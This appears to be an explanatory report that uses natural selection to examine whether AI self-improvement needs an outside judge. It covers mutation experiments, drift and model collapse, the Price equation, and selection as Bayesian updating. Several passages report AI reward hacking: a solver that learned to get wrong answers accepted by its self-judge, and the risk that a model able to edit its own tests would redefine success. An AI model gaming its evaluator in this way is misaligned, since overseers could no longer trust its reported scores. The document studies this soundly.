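# What natural selection shows about improvement without an evaluator of value

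## How does natural selection work when nothing judges its results?

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits become more common in a population because the organisms that carry them leave more offspring. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace published the idea together in 1858, and it remains the standard explanation of why living things fit their surroundings so closely. Several writers argue that no system can keep improving itself unless something outside it judges which changes are worth keeping. By a judge of value, they mean a person, program or function that scores candidates by a standard of worth that it represents, as a pigeon fancier scores birds by a picture of the ideal pigeon. Natural selection has become a test case for this claim because evolution produced eyes and brains, apparently without such a judge. Whether it counts against the claim depends on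 how selection works.

### Variation, heredity and reproduction

In *The Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin imagined wolves in a season when food is short and the main prey left is deer, the fastest animals they hunt. The swiftest and slimmest wolves then have the best chance of surviving. If their cubs inherit some of that speed, the next generation will be a little faster on average, and the process can repeat.

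The story depends on three conditions, which the geneticist Richard Lewontin later stated as general principles. In the 1978 wording quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, individuals of a species differ from one another, offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. Without heredity, the fast wolves would still eat better, but their cubs would be no faster than other cubs. Darwin also explained why numbers of offspring differ so much. Every population would grow without limit if all its young survived and bred, but hunger, disease, predators and a shortage of nesting sites prevent that.

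Biologists distinguish an organism's genotype, the inherited instructions in its DNA, from its phenotype, its body and behavior. Hunger and cold affect the phenotype, but offspring inherit the genotype, so a change in the instructions affects selection only through what it does to the organism. New instructions come from mutation, a change in the DNA sequence caused by a copying error or damage. Sexual reproduction adds recombination, which puts existing variants from the parents' DNA into new combinations. A lineage is an ancestor together with the descendants that carry its genotype forward.

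Fitness is the expected contribution of a type to later generations in a given environment. The actual contribution can differ by chance, since a fast wolf may drown before it breeds and a slow one may survive by luck. Such accidents shift the frequencies of types at random, which biologists call drift. Defining fitness as an expectation also helps with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses as the classical problem of fitness. If "the fittest" meant "those that survived", the statement that the fittest survive would be empty. It has content under this definition because an expectation can turn out wrong in a particular case.

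### What "blind" variation means

Biologists call mutation random, or blind. The biologist Jerry Coyne, in his introduction to Charlesworth's *Brian Charlesworth on the errors of a new paper* (2022), defines this to mean that the likelihood of a mutation does not depend on whether it would help or harm the organism in its situation. Some mutations can still be more common than others.

Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested this kind of blindness in 1943, using the bacterium *E. coli* and a virus that kills it. They grew many separate cultures, spread each on a plate with the virus, and counted the resistant survivors. If contact with the virus had caused the resistance, every culture should have given roughly the same number. If resistance arose by chance during the earlier growth, a culture where it arose early would contain many resistant cells, and most of the others would contain few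 or none. The counts varied enormously from culture to culture, as the second explanation predicts. Joshua and Esther Lederberg later showed this more directly by pressing a plate of colonies onto velvet and stamping copies onto new plates containing a virus or an antibiotic. Survivors appeared at the same positions on different copies, so the resistant cells must already have been on the original plate, which had not been exposed to either. Lenski (2017), in *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, draws the distinction these experiments established, that selection explains why resistant cells became common after exposure but not how they first arose.

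*Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* reports that accumulating evidence has overturned an assumption common in classical population genetics, that all mutations are equally probable. A DNA letter can change into any of three others, and only one of those changes is a "transition", a swap between chemically similar letters (A with G, or C with T). If all changes were equally likely, about 33% of single-letter mutations would be transitions. In *E. coli*, the figure is about 54%, according to *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations* (Sane, Parveen and Agashe, 2025).

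They also changed the bias. By deleting DNA-repair genes, they made strains whose mutations ranged from 97% transitions to 98% transversions, the other kind, and they measured the fitness effects of roughly 100 single mutations in each strain. The strains with mostly transversions had the highest proportion of beneficial mutations, while strains that exaggerated the normal bias had up to ten times fewer. Ordinary *E. coli* had long produced many transitions, and selection had already spread many of the useful ones, so the remaining useful mutations were more often transversions. A biased supply of mutations can thus greatly affect how fast a population adapts, even though mutations arise regardless of whether they are useful.

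One research group's results seem to challenge the idea that mutations arise regardless of whether they would be useful. *De novo rates of a Trypanosoma-resistant mutation in two human populations* (Melamed, Shemer and colleagues, 2025) found that a mutation that protects against African sleeping sickness arises significantly more often in Africans than in Europeans. The group had earlier reported the same pattern for the sickle-cell mutation, which protects against malaria in people with one copy and causes a severe disease in people with two.

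Charlesworth's criticism of the sickle-cell result is mainly statistical. The researchers had found nine new sickle-cell mutations in the sperm of seven African men and none in that of four European men. But five of the nine came from one man, and two each from two others. A single mutation in a cell that later gives rise to many sperm will show up many times, so it is safer to compare the number of men with new mutations, which was three of the seven Africans and none of the four Europeans. Charlesworth puts the probability of such a split by chance at about 11%. The direct calculation, 7/11 × 6/10 × 5/9, gives about 21%, which makes the evidence for a difference between the groups even weaker.

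His criticism came before the sleeping-sickness result and does not refute it. But a mutation's higher rate in the population where it is useful does not show that its usefulness raised the rate, and Charlesworth knows of no mechanism by which it could. A related idea is that selection has lowered the mutation rate of the most important genes. Sofia Radrizzani and Laurence Hurst found no evidence of this in the largest collection yet of spontaneous mutations in *E. coli* and baker's yeast, according to the University of Bath's *No need to rewrite Darwin's theory of evolution, study finds* (2026).

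In some exceptional cases, the environment does induce a useful heritable change. For example, many bacteria can copy a piece of an invading virus's DNA into their own genome, which makes them and their descendants immune to that virus. Lenski treats this as a special case and presumes that the machinery for it evolved in the ordinary way, by selection among undirected mutations.

### The breeder and the wolf

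Darwin named natural selection by analogy with the work of breeders, who do judge their animals. Much of his evidence came from pigeon fanciers, cattle farmers and racehorse owners, as the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Natural Selection* recounts. A breeder who wants faster greyhounds mates the dogs that come closest to what he wants, which Darwin called methodical selection. He also described unconscious selection, in which owners keep their best dogs without intending to change the breed, but still change it over many generations. *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection"* (Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández, 2026) describes unconscious selection as a bridge between the breeder and nature, because it has no set goal. It still depends on owners preferring some dogs to others. No one chooses among wild wolves; the slow ones starve, and the next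 generation descends from the ones that ate.

Breeders' preferences can produce animals that would not survive without help. Darwin mentions a report that, among the best short-beaked tumbler pigeons, more chicks died in the egg than managed to break out of it, so fanciers helped them hatch. The short beak persisted because people liked it, but in a wild population a chick that cannot hatch on its own leaves no descendants.

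Many of Darwin's readers nevertheless read a chooser into his theory, and his own prose encouraged them. In 1859 he wrote that natural selection "is daily and hourly scrutinising" every variation. The comparison of editions at Darwin Online shows that he inserted the word "metaphorically" the following year. By the third edition, in 1861, he had conceded that the term was literally a misnomer and explained that by "Nature" he meant only the combined action of many natural laws. Wallace, in a letter to Darwin of 2 July 1866, complained that intelligent critics still thought selection needed "the constant watching of an intelligent 'chooser'". He blamed the comparison with breeders and Darwin's habit of personifying nature, and he urged Darwin to use Herbert Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest" instead. Wallace called the process "self acting" and wrote that nature did not so much select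 special variations as exterminate the worst ones.

### A worked example

A numerical example makes "self acting" more precise. In a population of one million asexual organisms, 990,000 belong to an old type with fitness 1.0, so each leaves one descendant on average in the next generation. The other 10,000 belong to a new type with fitness 1.1. One generation later, there are still 990,000 of the old type but 11,000 of the new. The new type's share has risen from 1% to 11,000/1,001,000, or about 1.1%.

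The odds, meaning the number of new-type organisms for each old-type one, are easier to follow than the share. They start at 1/99. Each generation multiplies the new type's numbers by 1.1 and the old type's by 1.0, so the odds after *t* generations are (1/99) × 1.1^*t*. To reach a share of 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, the odds must grow by a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801. This takes ln 9,801 / ln 1.1, or about 96, generations.

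| Generation | Odds, new to old | Share of new type |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 24 | 0.10 | 9% |
| 48 | 0.98 | 49% |
| 72 | 9.7 | 91% |
| 96 | 95 | 99% |

A smaller advantage gives the same curve over a longer time. With fitness 1.01, the takeover needs about 924 generations. The population has to be large for the calculation to hold, because drift can easily wipe out a type with only a few members.

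A type's new share of the population equals its old share times its fitness, divided by the population's average fitness. Researchers fit this rule to real data. *Fitness Inference from Short-Read Data*, for example, uses a version of it to describe how the frequencies of viral variants change as an H5N1 influenza virus evolves within its hosts.

Nothing in the calculation represents a goal, such as an ideal organism, or measures distance from one. Its only inputs are how many organisms of each type exist and how fast each type multiplies. The average fitness is just a total that makes the shares add up to 100%. The new type therefore takes over as quickly in a population that is dying out as in a stable one. With fitness values of 0.99 and 0.90, the ratio is still 1.1 and the new type still reaches 99% in about 96 generations, but by then the million organisms have dwindled to fewer than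 4,000.

Natural selection also doesn't always make one type replace the others. In organisms with two copies of each gene, individuals with one copy of a variant can be fitter than those with two copies or none, as happens with the sickle-cell variant where malaria is common. Suppose, for illustration, that people with no sickle-cell copy have fitness 0.9, people with one copy 1.0 and people with two copies 0.1. The variant then settles at 10% of all gene copies, and 1% of babies in every generation inherit the disease. Coyne points out that a mutation that protected against malaria in either one copy or two would be better. Such a mutation could spread if it arose, but the process includes no search for it.

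Experimenters have watched such takeovers happen. Around 1950 Aaron Novick and Leo Szilard grew *E. coli* in a vessel with a steady inflow of nutrients and counted the cells that carried a harmless, recognisable mutation. The number of these mutants rose steadily, as expected, then suddenly collapsed before starting to climb again. Novick and Szilard suspected that a beneficial mutation had arisen in a cell without this marker, and that the cell's descendants had displaced all the other bacteria, including the marked mutants. To test this, they grew bacteria from before and after the collapse together. The later bacteria outcompeted the earlier ones, whichever strain carried the marker.

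Lenski has run a much longer experiment since 1988, with twelve populations of *E. coli* living on a small supply of glucose. Each day 1% of every population is moved to a fresh flask, where it grows a hundredfold in between six and seven generations. Nobody inspects the cells or picks out the promising ones, yet after 50,000 generations a typical population had become about 70% fitter than its ancestor. Lenski did choose the sugar and the timetable, and whether such conditions amount to a judge is a separate question.

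Darwin thought that enough rounds of this kind could turn a patch of light-sensitive tissue into an eye, with each small gain in sensitivity spreading before the next one arose. The mammalian immune system also evolved, and it appears to run its own selection process, in which cells that happen to bind an invader multiply and most others do not. If accidental variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction are enough to build an eye and an immune system, why would any self-improving system need a judge?

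## Who says that self-improvement needs an outside judge, and what is their argument?

Most of the writers who claim that self-improvement needs an outside judge are writing about artificial intelligence. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a machine able to design better machines could start a chain in which each machine builds a more capable successor. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Parts of it are now ordinary engineering, since language models write code, generate training examples and criticise their own answers. Writers disagree about what makes a change to such a system an improvement.

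### Four versions of the claim

In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue that recursion does not by itself lead to improvement. A language model can produce unlimited text, code and plans, but if it also sets the target and judges the results, a rising score may mean only that its outputs increasingly match its own standard. They say improvement needs a criterion that the current model does not determine, such as an experiment's result, a program's measured speed or the output of a proof checker, software that tests every step of a mathematical proof. The criterion need not involve people. A chess program can generate all its own practice games and still improve, because it cannot change what counts as checkmate.

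In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) imagines a closed system, with no inputs or outputs, and an observer outside it who measures how well an agent inside performs. The observer's assessment never reaches the agent. The agent learns instead from stand-ins within the system, such as a reward function or a critic, and without such feedback it only modifies itself rather than improving. Schaul argues that the agent can still master any capability if the feedback is informative and stays aligned with what the observer measures, the agent's experience is broad enough, and it has enough computing power.

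Schaul's example is an agent that invents mathematical statements and tries to prove them. A proof checker inside the system rewards each new proof, while the observer waits for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproven when Schaul wrote. Schaul calls this system closed because nothing enters it. Zenil and colleagues would call it open because the agent cannot influence the checker's verdicts. The two papers therefore disagree less than their use of these words suggests. This report follows Zenil and colleagues in using "closed loop" to mean a process whose candidates, targets and verdicts all come from the system being changed.

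Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) reached a similar position in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers. They say a system improves itself when it helps produce a better version of itself or its outputs, and some evaluator defines "better". They rank evaluators from most to least reliable: proof checkers, tests that run the code, learned judges such as a language model that grades answers, and a model's own confidence. Systems with more reliable evaluators tended to improve more, though Chen and colleagues offer this as an impression of the literature, not a measured law.

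In the Mirror Loop study, models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. Informational change fell by 55% over the rounds, and a single outside check in the third round made it rise again. This measure shows how much the answers changed, not how good they were.

Chen and colleagues also raise a problem that better checking would not solve. People still decide which research questions are worth asking, a skill often called research taste. Part of this skill is judging whether a proposed project is sound, which researchers can at least test. Another part is noticing when a question no longer matters even though the system still scores well on it. A system with a perfectly reliable checker could keep answering that question indefinitely.

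Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) make the most categorical case for an outside judge in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*. They built MetaRSI-v1, in which a language model diagnoses its own failures and then changes its training data, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or the prompts and tools around it. The same model does every job except scoring, and it cannot edit the final tests or the rules for releasing a new version. If it could, they argue, it could raise its score by changing the definition of success, and from the inside this would look exactly like a gain in ability.

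One round of this process raised a mid-sized model's average on four benchmarks by 10.9 points. The second round added 7.2 points and the fifth only 1.4. Tan and colleagues connect this decline to their proposed law that every gain in capability comes from outside the loop. They reason that a model lacking some piece of knowledge cannot write correct training examples of it, so the knowledge has to come from a document, an instrument or a person. They add that the law would fail if examples written by a model without the knowledge turned out to help.

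The falling gains are weak evidence for this law, since many methods of improvement have diminishing returns. Taken literally, the law is also false of evolution. In Luria and Delbrück's experiment, resistance to the virus arose inside the bacterial cultures before the virus was added, and the virus only killed the cells that lacked resistance. If killing those cells counts as importing a gain, the law is compatible with natural selection, but then it means only that something outside has to sort the variants, not that the ability itself must come from outside.

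### Three different requirements

The arguments above don't separate three things that improvement might need. The first is a judge of value, as defined earlier. The second is independent correction, meaning feedback on results that comes from outside the system being improved and that the system can't rewrite. The third is an internal evaluator, a part of the system that rates the available options and so determines what is relevant to the system.

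| Requirement | In a machine | Among living things |
|---|---|---|
| Judge of value | A reward model that grades answers | A pigeon fancier with an ideal bird in mind |
| Independent correction | A crash when faulty code runs | A wolf's death from hunger |
| Internal evaluator | A program's estimate of which problem to try next | Pain or appetite |

An examiner with a fixed answer key is both a judge and a source of independent correction, but a system can have one without the other. If engineers let a model retrain its own reward model, the model has a judge but no independent correction. Starvation corrects wolves without a judge, since it doesn't represent any standard of what a wolf should be.

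Zenil and colleagues argue for independent correction. Tan and colleagues want a scorer, but they would keep it out of the system's reach so that the system can't rewrite its own results, which is also an argument for independence. Schaul's observer judges value, but it only watches. Research taste means having a good internal evaluator, and the biologist Johannes Jaeger and colleagues make a similar but much broader argument that organisms pick out what is relevant to them in a way no algorithm can.

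The wolves and bacteria in the previous section count against the claim that improvement needs a judge of value, but not against the claim that it needs independent correction. Natural selection provides that correction, because an organism that dies cannot change the result.

### Why copying oneself leads nowhere

The formal argument begins with a model that learns only to match its own output. Call the current model Q and its successor R. In training, R predicts outputs that Q has produced, and it pays a penalty of −log R(x) for each output x, where R(x) is the probability it gave to that output. The average penalty comes to

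H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

H(Q) is the entropy of Q, a measure of how unpredictable its outputs are, and does not depend on R. D(Q‖R), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the added penalty for differing from Q. It is never negative and is zero only when R equals Q, so the best possible successor is an exact copy.

For example, suppose Q gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question 70% of the time. An exact copy has an average penalty of 0.88 bits. A successor that gives the right answer 90% of the time has a higher penalty, 1.10 bits, because Q gives the wrong answer 30% of the time and the successor assigns it a probability of only 10%. Training would push the better model back toward 70%, because the objective measures only agreement with Q, not whether an answer is right.

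Zenil and colleagues illustrated the point with a small experiment. They took 48 hidden rules, each of which generates a string of zeros and ones, and gave a program the first eight digits of each string. In each of 14 rounds, the program chose a rule that fitted its evidence and then added a digit to that evidence. In the closed version, the chosen rule supplied the new digit. The program predicted the rest of the string with 53.8% accuracy, not much better than a coin toss, and found only one of the 48 rules. In another version, each round revealed a true digit from a random position. Accuracy reached 99.0%, and the program found 42 of the rules. When the program could request the digit whose prediction was least certain, it found all 48.

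In every version, the program's chosen rule fitted all the evidence it had accepted, so its internal consistency could not show whether it was making progress. The closed version was almost certain to fail, since eight digits cannot separate rules that begin in the same way. In the version with random digits, the true digits eliminated wrong rules without anyone rating the rules or picking out informative digits, so the correction was independent but involved no judge of value. The program also needed a way to search for rules and drop those that no longer fitted.

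### Drift, or evolution with selection switched off

In practice, a model cannot even copy itself exactly, because it learns from a limited sample. Suppose the next model learns from *n* outputs of the current one and reproduces each item as often as it appears in that sample. Any item missing from the sample is lost permanently, because each later model learns only from its predecessor's outputs.

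Let H now stand for diversity, the chance that two items drawn at random from a model's output differ. Two draws from the new model come from the same one of the *n* samples with probability 1/*n*, in which case they are identical. Otherwise they come from different samples, which differ with probability H. The expected diversity of the new model is therefore (1 − 1/*n*)H, and after *t* generations it is (1 − 1/*n*)^*t* times the original. With *n* = 200, diversity falls by an average of half a percent per generation, and half of it is gone after about 138 generations (ln 0.5 / ln 0.995). Eventually only one item remains, and which one it is depends on chance. Researchers call the degradation of models through repeated training on model output "model collapse", and this calculation isolates one cause of it.

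Population geneticists have used the same calculation for about a century. In the Wright–Fisher model, each generation of *n* gene copies is a random sample of the one before. Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, connected this model with the loss of variety in language models. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, showed that a simple learner retrained on its parent's output reproduces the Wright–Fisher model exactly.

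The basic Wright–Fisher model leaves out both selection and mutation. Every type has the same fitness, so a type's expected share in the next generation is its present share, just as the best successor to Q is Q. Any change comes from drift. The formal argument therefore describes evolution without selection, and biologists would not expect such a population to adapt. For it to adapt, one would have to add new mutations and let some types leave more copies than others because of how they fare in their surroundings. The second addition is independent correction. Neither addition requires a judge of value, so the argument doesn't support the claim that improvement needs one.

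### How much outside information is enough?

Gilestro also worked out what happens if each generation learns from *m* real samples as well as the *n* inherited ones. In population genetics, the real samples would be immigrants from a population that never changes. When *m* is much smaller than *n*, a short calculation gives the result. Drift removes a share 1/*n* of the diversity in each generation. About 2*m*/*n* of all pairs of samples now include a real one, and this moves diversity by the same fraction of the distance back toward H\*, the diversity of the real data. Loss and gain balance when

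H/*n* = (2*m*/*n*)(H\* − H), so H = H\* × 2*m*/(2*m* + 1).

Gilestro finds that diversity settles at two thirds of its level in the real data when each generation includes one real sample, and at 95% when it includes ten. These levels are the same whether there are two hundred other samples or two million, because the size of the inherited sample cancels out. Conservation biologists have a similar rule of thumb, that one migrant per generation is enough to keep a small population connected to a larger one.

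Common items dominate this measure of diversity, so it makes the problem look easier than it is. Preserving rare items takes far more real data. An item that makes up one in ten thousand of the real data has only a 63% chance of appearing at all in 10,000 real samples, and it can still vanish when the next model draws its own sample. Gilestro concludes that the rarest item that must be kept should determine the amount of real data.

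The share of outside data can even shrink toward zero without harm, if it shrinks slowly enough. Chen and colleagues attribute to Zenil the claim that self-training degenerates if this share vanishes over time, but Zenil and colleagues now reject that claim as too strong. In their model, which ignores sampling errors, each generation mixes some of the true distribution into the current one. If the true distribution's share is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the original error still disappears, because the sum of the shares grows without limit. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the sum stays finite and half of the original error never goes away.

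Both calculations are about preserving what the real data already contain. Immigration from an unchanging source can stop a population from losing variants, but it cannot take the population beyond the source. For that, variants that the source lacks have to arise, and something has to make the useful ones more common.

Trained neural networks only roughly follow the formula. Gilestro found that two networks that generate sequences spread some probability onto items they had never seen. They collapsed more slowly than drift predicts but kept producing spurious items. A network that draws handwritten digits did the opposite and concentrated on its most common drawings. Trained only on its own output, it went from thirty kinds of digit to one within fifteen generations. Mixing in about 10% real digits each generation preserved all thirty kinds, whereas the simple model needed about 5% to keep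 95% of its diversity. Gilestro reproduced both departures from the formula by adding one adjustable bias to the copying step.

Yoon and colleagues found a larger departure in an image generator that they repeatedly trained on its own pictures. The results depended mostly on a setting that controls how strongly each image follows its text prompt. Low settings made the pictures blurrier with each round, while high settings led to saturated colors and repetitive patterns. Drift makes a population less varied in a random direction, but these pictures changed in a consistent direction. Yoon and colleagues modelled the change as truncation selection, in which individuals at one extreme of a trait contribute nothing to the next generation. Even with 90% real images mixed in, the measured distance from the original pictures doubled in six rounds.

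So the number of real samples does not guarantee safety when the copying is biased. The experiment also shows that selection alone is not enough for improvement. The loop consistently favored some images over others, but no outside result counted against the ones it favored.

### What happens to organisms without selection

Biologists can nearly eliminate selection in living organisms. In a mutation-accumulation experiment, they keep many separate lines and start each new generation of a line from one or a few individuals picked at random. With microbes, they usually pick a single colony and let it grow before picking again. Because the chosen individual has no competitors, a harmful mutation can persist as easily as a neutral one, unless it kills or sterilises its carrier.

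In 1990, Lin Chao grew twenty lines of a virus that infects bacteria, starting each new population from a single virus. After forty rounds, average fitness had fallen by 22%. In 1996, Dan Andersson and Diarmaid Hughes followed 444 lines of the bacterium *Salmonella* for about 1,700 generations. None became fitter, and five clearly became less fit. The number was small because bacteria mutate much more slowly than this kind of virus.

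Both experiments tested an idea that the geneticist Hermann Muller published in 1964. In an asexual population, the individuals with the fewest harmful mutations may all die or fail to reproduce by chance. Without recombination, the survivors cannot combine the undamaged parts of their genomes to rebuild the lost type, so it returns only if a rare mutation undoes the damage. The next-best type is now the best, until it disappears too. Biologists call this Muller's ratchet, because a ratchet turns in only one direction.

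Gilestro compares the ratchet to the permanent loss of rare items in model collapse, but the two are only partly alike. In the resampling model, drift removes variety but adds no errors. Organisms, however, keep acquiring new mutations. Most of those that affect fitness are harmful, and fitness falls because nothing removes them.

Suzanne Estes and Michael Lynch tested what would reverse the decline. They took lines of the nematode worm *C. elegans* that had accumulated mutations over many generations, each founded by a single worm, and let them compete in large populations. Some lines recovered only partly, but average fitness returned to its original level in fewer than 80 generations, they reported in 2003. Nobody picked out the healthier worms, and the researchers measured fitness only to track the result. Competition among the worms turned decline into recovery, which is strong evidence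 that improvement can depend on independent correction without a judge of value. Lenski's populations of *E. coli*, which improved for 50,000 generations, had millions of competing cells from the start.

### Can a model improve by judging itself?

The formal argument covers only systems that imitate themselves. A system might instead grade its own outputs and learn from the ones it rates highest. This internal evaluator would give its changes a direction, but they might not be improvements.

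Gilestro simulated an extreme case, with 60 agents that evolved for 80 generations. When each agent's score depended on its true performance, the population came close to the best possible solution. When the score depended only on how much an agent agreed with the others, the population settled on a shared wrong answer. Gilestro acknowledges that this outcome is built into the rule, since rewarding agreement can only produce agreement. Only evidence from real models can show whether they fail in the same way. Chen and colleagues describe research in which models that used their own confidence as a reward most strongly reinforced the mistakes they were surest of.

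*Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) is an apparent exception. The researchers had a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, write practice integration problems, solve them and mark its own solutions without an answer key. They tested it on the qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a contest for university students. Its score rose by eight points to 43%, slightly above the 42% of GPT-4o, a much larger model, and then levelled off. The researchers describe this as a complete self-improvement loop without external validation. The exam has only 20 problems, so the gain amounts to fewer than two more correct answers, but the model did improve.

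Some of the correction came from how the researchers set up the judge, which was the original version of the model, kept fixed throughout training. As the solver changed, it could produce answers that the judge wrongly accepted, but it could not alter the judge. The loop was therefore not closed by the definition given earlier, because the changing model did not produce the verdicts. The practice problems also had an outside source, since the model generated them as variants of real exam questions. People had already chosen a relevant and well-posed set of tasks.

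Finding an integral can take ingenuity, but checking a proposed answer only requires differentiating it by routine rules. A model that has learned those rules from human texts can often recognise a correct solution that it could not reliably find. On a simpler set of integrals with known answers, the judge wrongly accepted or rejected about 10% of solutions and the solver still improved, so the judge evidently does not have to be perfect. It also does not have to be stronger than the solver. In another experiment, GPT-4o, which scored 42% on these problems, judged a model that already scored 50%, and that model improved to 67%.

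The same researchers showed how easily the arrangement can fail. They used a game called Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7. They tried four sets of instructions for the judge. With three of them, the solver eventually found ways to get wrong answers accepted, so its self-awarded score rose above its true one. Only the most explicit instructions prevented this, and they improved the solver about as much as an ordinary program that checked the arithmetic. Simonds and colleagues needed that program to tell the good instructions from the bad ones, because judging by the solver's own rewards, they would have thought that all was going well.

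They suspect that the integration model levelled off because its judge stayed fixed, and they propose improving the judge and the solver together in future systems. This might allow further improvement, but the two could also develop the same mistakes, and a system that relied only on its own verdicts could not detect them.

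## Does the environment count as a judge?

The most common reply to the counterexample is that the environment is natural selection's evaluator. Cold, hunger and predators separate the organisms that leave descendants from those that don't, much as tests separate working programs from broken ones. This reply has some mathematical support, since the equations of selection closely resemble those of learning. But the resemblance does not settle whether the environment represents a standard of worth, as a pigeon breeder does.

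### The Price equation

In 1970, George Price published an equation that splits any change in a population's average into two parts. For a trait z, such as running speed, the equation is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

The left side is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next. On the right, w is relative fitness, which here means the number of descendants a type actually left, whether or not luck played a part, divided by the population's average. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness with the trait, which is positive when faster animals leave more descendants. In the last term, Δz is the difference in the trait between a type's offspring and the type itself, and E averages these differences, giving more weight to types with more descendants.

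Suppose half of a wolf population runs at 50 km/h with relative fitness 0.8, and the other half runs at 60 km/h with relative fitness 1.2. The slow wolves then produce 40% of the cubs and the fast wolves 60%. If cubs run exactly as fast as their parents, the average speed rises from 55 to 56 km/h. The covariance between speed and fitness is 1, and the last term is zero. If speed is not heritable and every cub runs at 55 km/h, the covariance is still 1, but the last term is 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1. The two terms cancel, so the average speed stays at 55 km/h.

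Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, rewrites the equation in a form that also covers machine learning:

change = Mf + b + ξ.

For a single trait, f is the slope of fitness against the trait and M is the trait's variance. Among the wolves, relative fitness rises by 0.04 for each km/h and the variance is 25, so the product is again 1. With several traits, M becomes a table of their variances and covariances, so a population with no variation in some direction cannot move that way, even if that would be useful. The term b covers changes in the trait values, as in the last term of Price's equation, and ξ is random noise. Gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network's parameters in the direction that improves its performance, has the same form. Adam, a common refinement of gradient descent, also has this form, with momentum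 from earlier steps as part of b.

An engineer who uses these methods starts with a performance function and calculates the next set of parameters from it. In the Price equation, w is instead calculated from the result, as a type's new share divided by its old one. Frank calls the equation purely descriptive for this reason. It also applies to things that nobody would call judged, such as pebbles on a beach. When waves carry off the smaller ones, the average size rises by exactly the covariance between size and staying put. So the equation cannot show whether a change came from a breeder, the weather or luck.

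### Selection as Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule tells a reasoner how to revise the probability of a hypothesis after seeing some data. The new probability is the old one, multiplied by the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true and divided by the overall probability of the data. The rule for selection in the first section has the same form:

new share = old share × fitness / average fitness.

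Natural selection matches Bayesian updating mathematically, with a type's share of the population corresponding to the probability of a hypothesis, and its fitness to the likelihood, which is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the data. Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp (2025), in *Redefining Fitness*, credit Marc Harper with first proving the match. They go further and propose defining a type's fitness by how well it predicts its environment.

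Their simplest example has two types and two environments. The types could be plants suited to dry years and plants suited to wet years. Each plant leaves two descendants on average after a year that suits it and half a descendant after one that doesn't. If the types start out equally common, a dry year raises the dry-year plants to 80% of the population, and a second dry year raises them to 94%. A wet year takes them back to 80%. A statistician who began undecided between "80% of years are dry" and "80% of years are wet" would give the first hypothesis the same probabilities after seeing the same years.

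In the long run, the average growth rate of a type is

ln α − H(E) − D.

Here α measures how much growth the environment allows, 2.5 in this example. H(E) is the entropy of the environment, or how unpredictable the years are. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real frequencies of dry and wet years and the frequencies that the type's growth implies. If 80% of years are dry, D is zero for the dry-year plants, and their growth rate is 0.92 − 0.50 = 0.42 per year. For the wet-year plants D is 0.83, so their growth rate is −0.42. The type with the smallest D takes over.

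Selection matches Bayes' rule exactly only when it acts alone on asexual organisms with one copy of each gene. Even then, the environment is not a judge, because the weather corresponds to the data in Bayes' rule, and data do not assess hypotheses. A dry year counts against the wet-year plants only because of how those plants grow. The plants do not make forecasts either, since their "predictions" are a statistician's way of writing down growth rates. On this reading, the environment is a source of evidence, and therefore a form of independent correction.

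### How much information selection takes in

In the first section's worked example, a new type went from 1% of a population to nearly all of it. Picking one type out of a hundred equally common ones takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of information, so the takeover provides that much information about what survives in that environment.

That figure assumes that selection made the outcome practically certain. A type at 1% has a 1% chance of taking over by drift, and a takeover by drift carries no information about the environment. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) account for this by measuring how far selection shifts the probability of each outcome from its value under drift alone. For a single new gene copy among 100, their formula gives the full 6.6 bits if selection guarantees that the copy takes over, 2.3 bits if selection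 raises its chance to 50%, and 0.2 bits at 10%.

A population loses relative fitness in gaining these bits. J. B. S. Haldane calculated the loss in 1957, and *Selection As Noisy Channel*, from the research blog Fruit of Preterition, derives it in a few lines. Let p be the new type's share and s its small fitness advantage. In each generation, the population's average fitness is about s(1 − p) lower than it would be if everyone belonged to the new type, and the share grows by about sp(1 − p). Dividing the first by the second gives a shortfall of 1/p for each unit of growth in p, and adding this up from the starting share p₀ to 1 gives −ln p₀. Because s cancels out, the total is the same whether the new type takes over quickly or slowly. For a type that starts at 1%, the population loses a total of 4.6 in relative fitness, which is 6.6 bits expressed in natural-logarithm units.

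A population can bear only so much lost fitness per generation, which suggests a limit on how fast selection can add genetic information. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, estimated this loss at 0.199 per generation, or about 0.29 bits. From this he estimated that around 10⁸ bits (about 12.5 megabytes) had accumulated since the start of the Cambrian period, which he dated to 500 million years ago.

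Robert Worden reached a similar limit in 1995 and restated and defended it in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022). If each pair of parents has N offspring, a species can gain at most about log₂(N/2) bits of information per generation in the long run. With four offspring per pair and a stable population, half the offspring survive to breed, and the limit is one bit. Worden counts only information that appears in bodies and behavior. For example, a species that goes from an even mix of blue and brown eyes to all blue has gained one bit.

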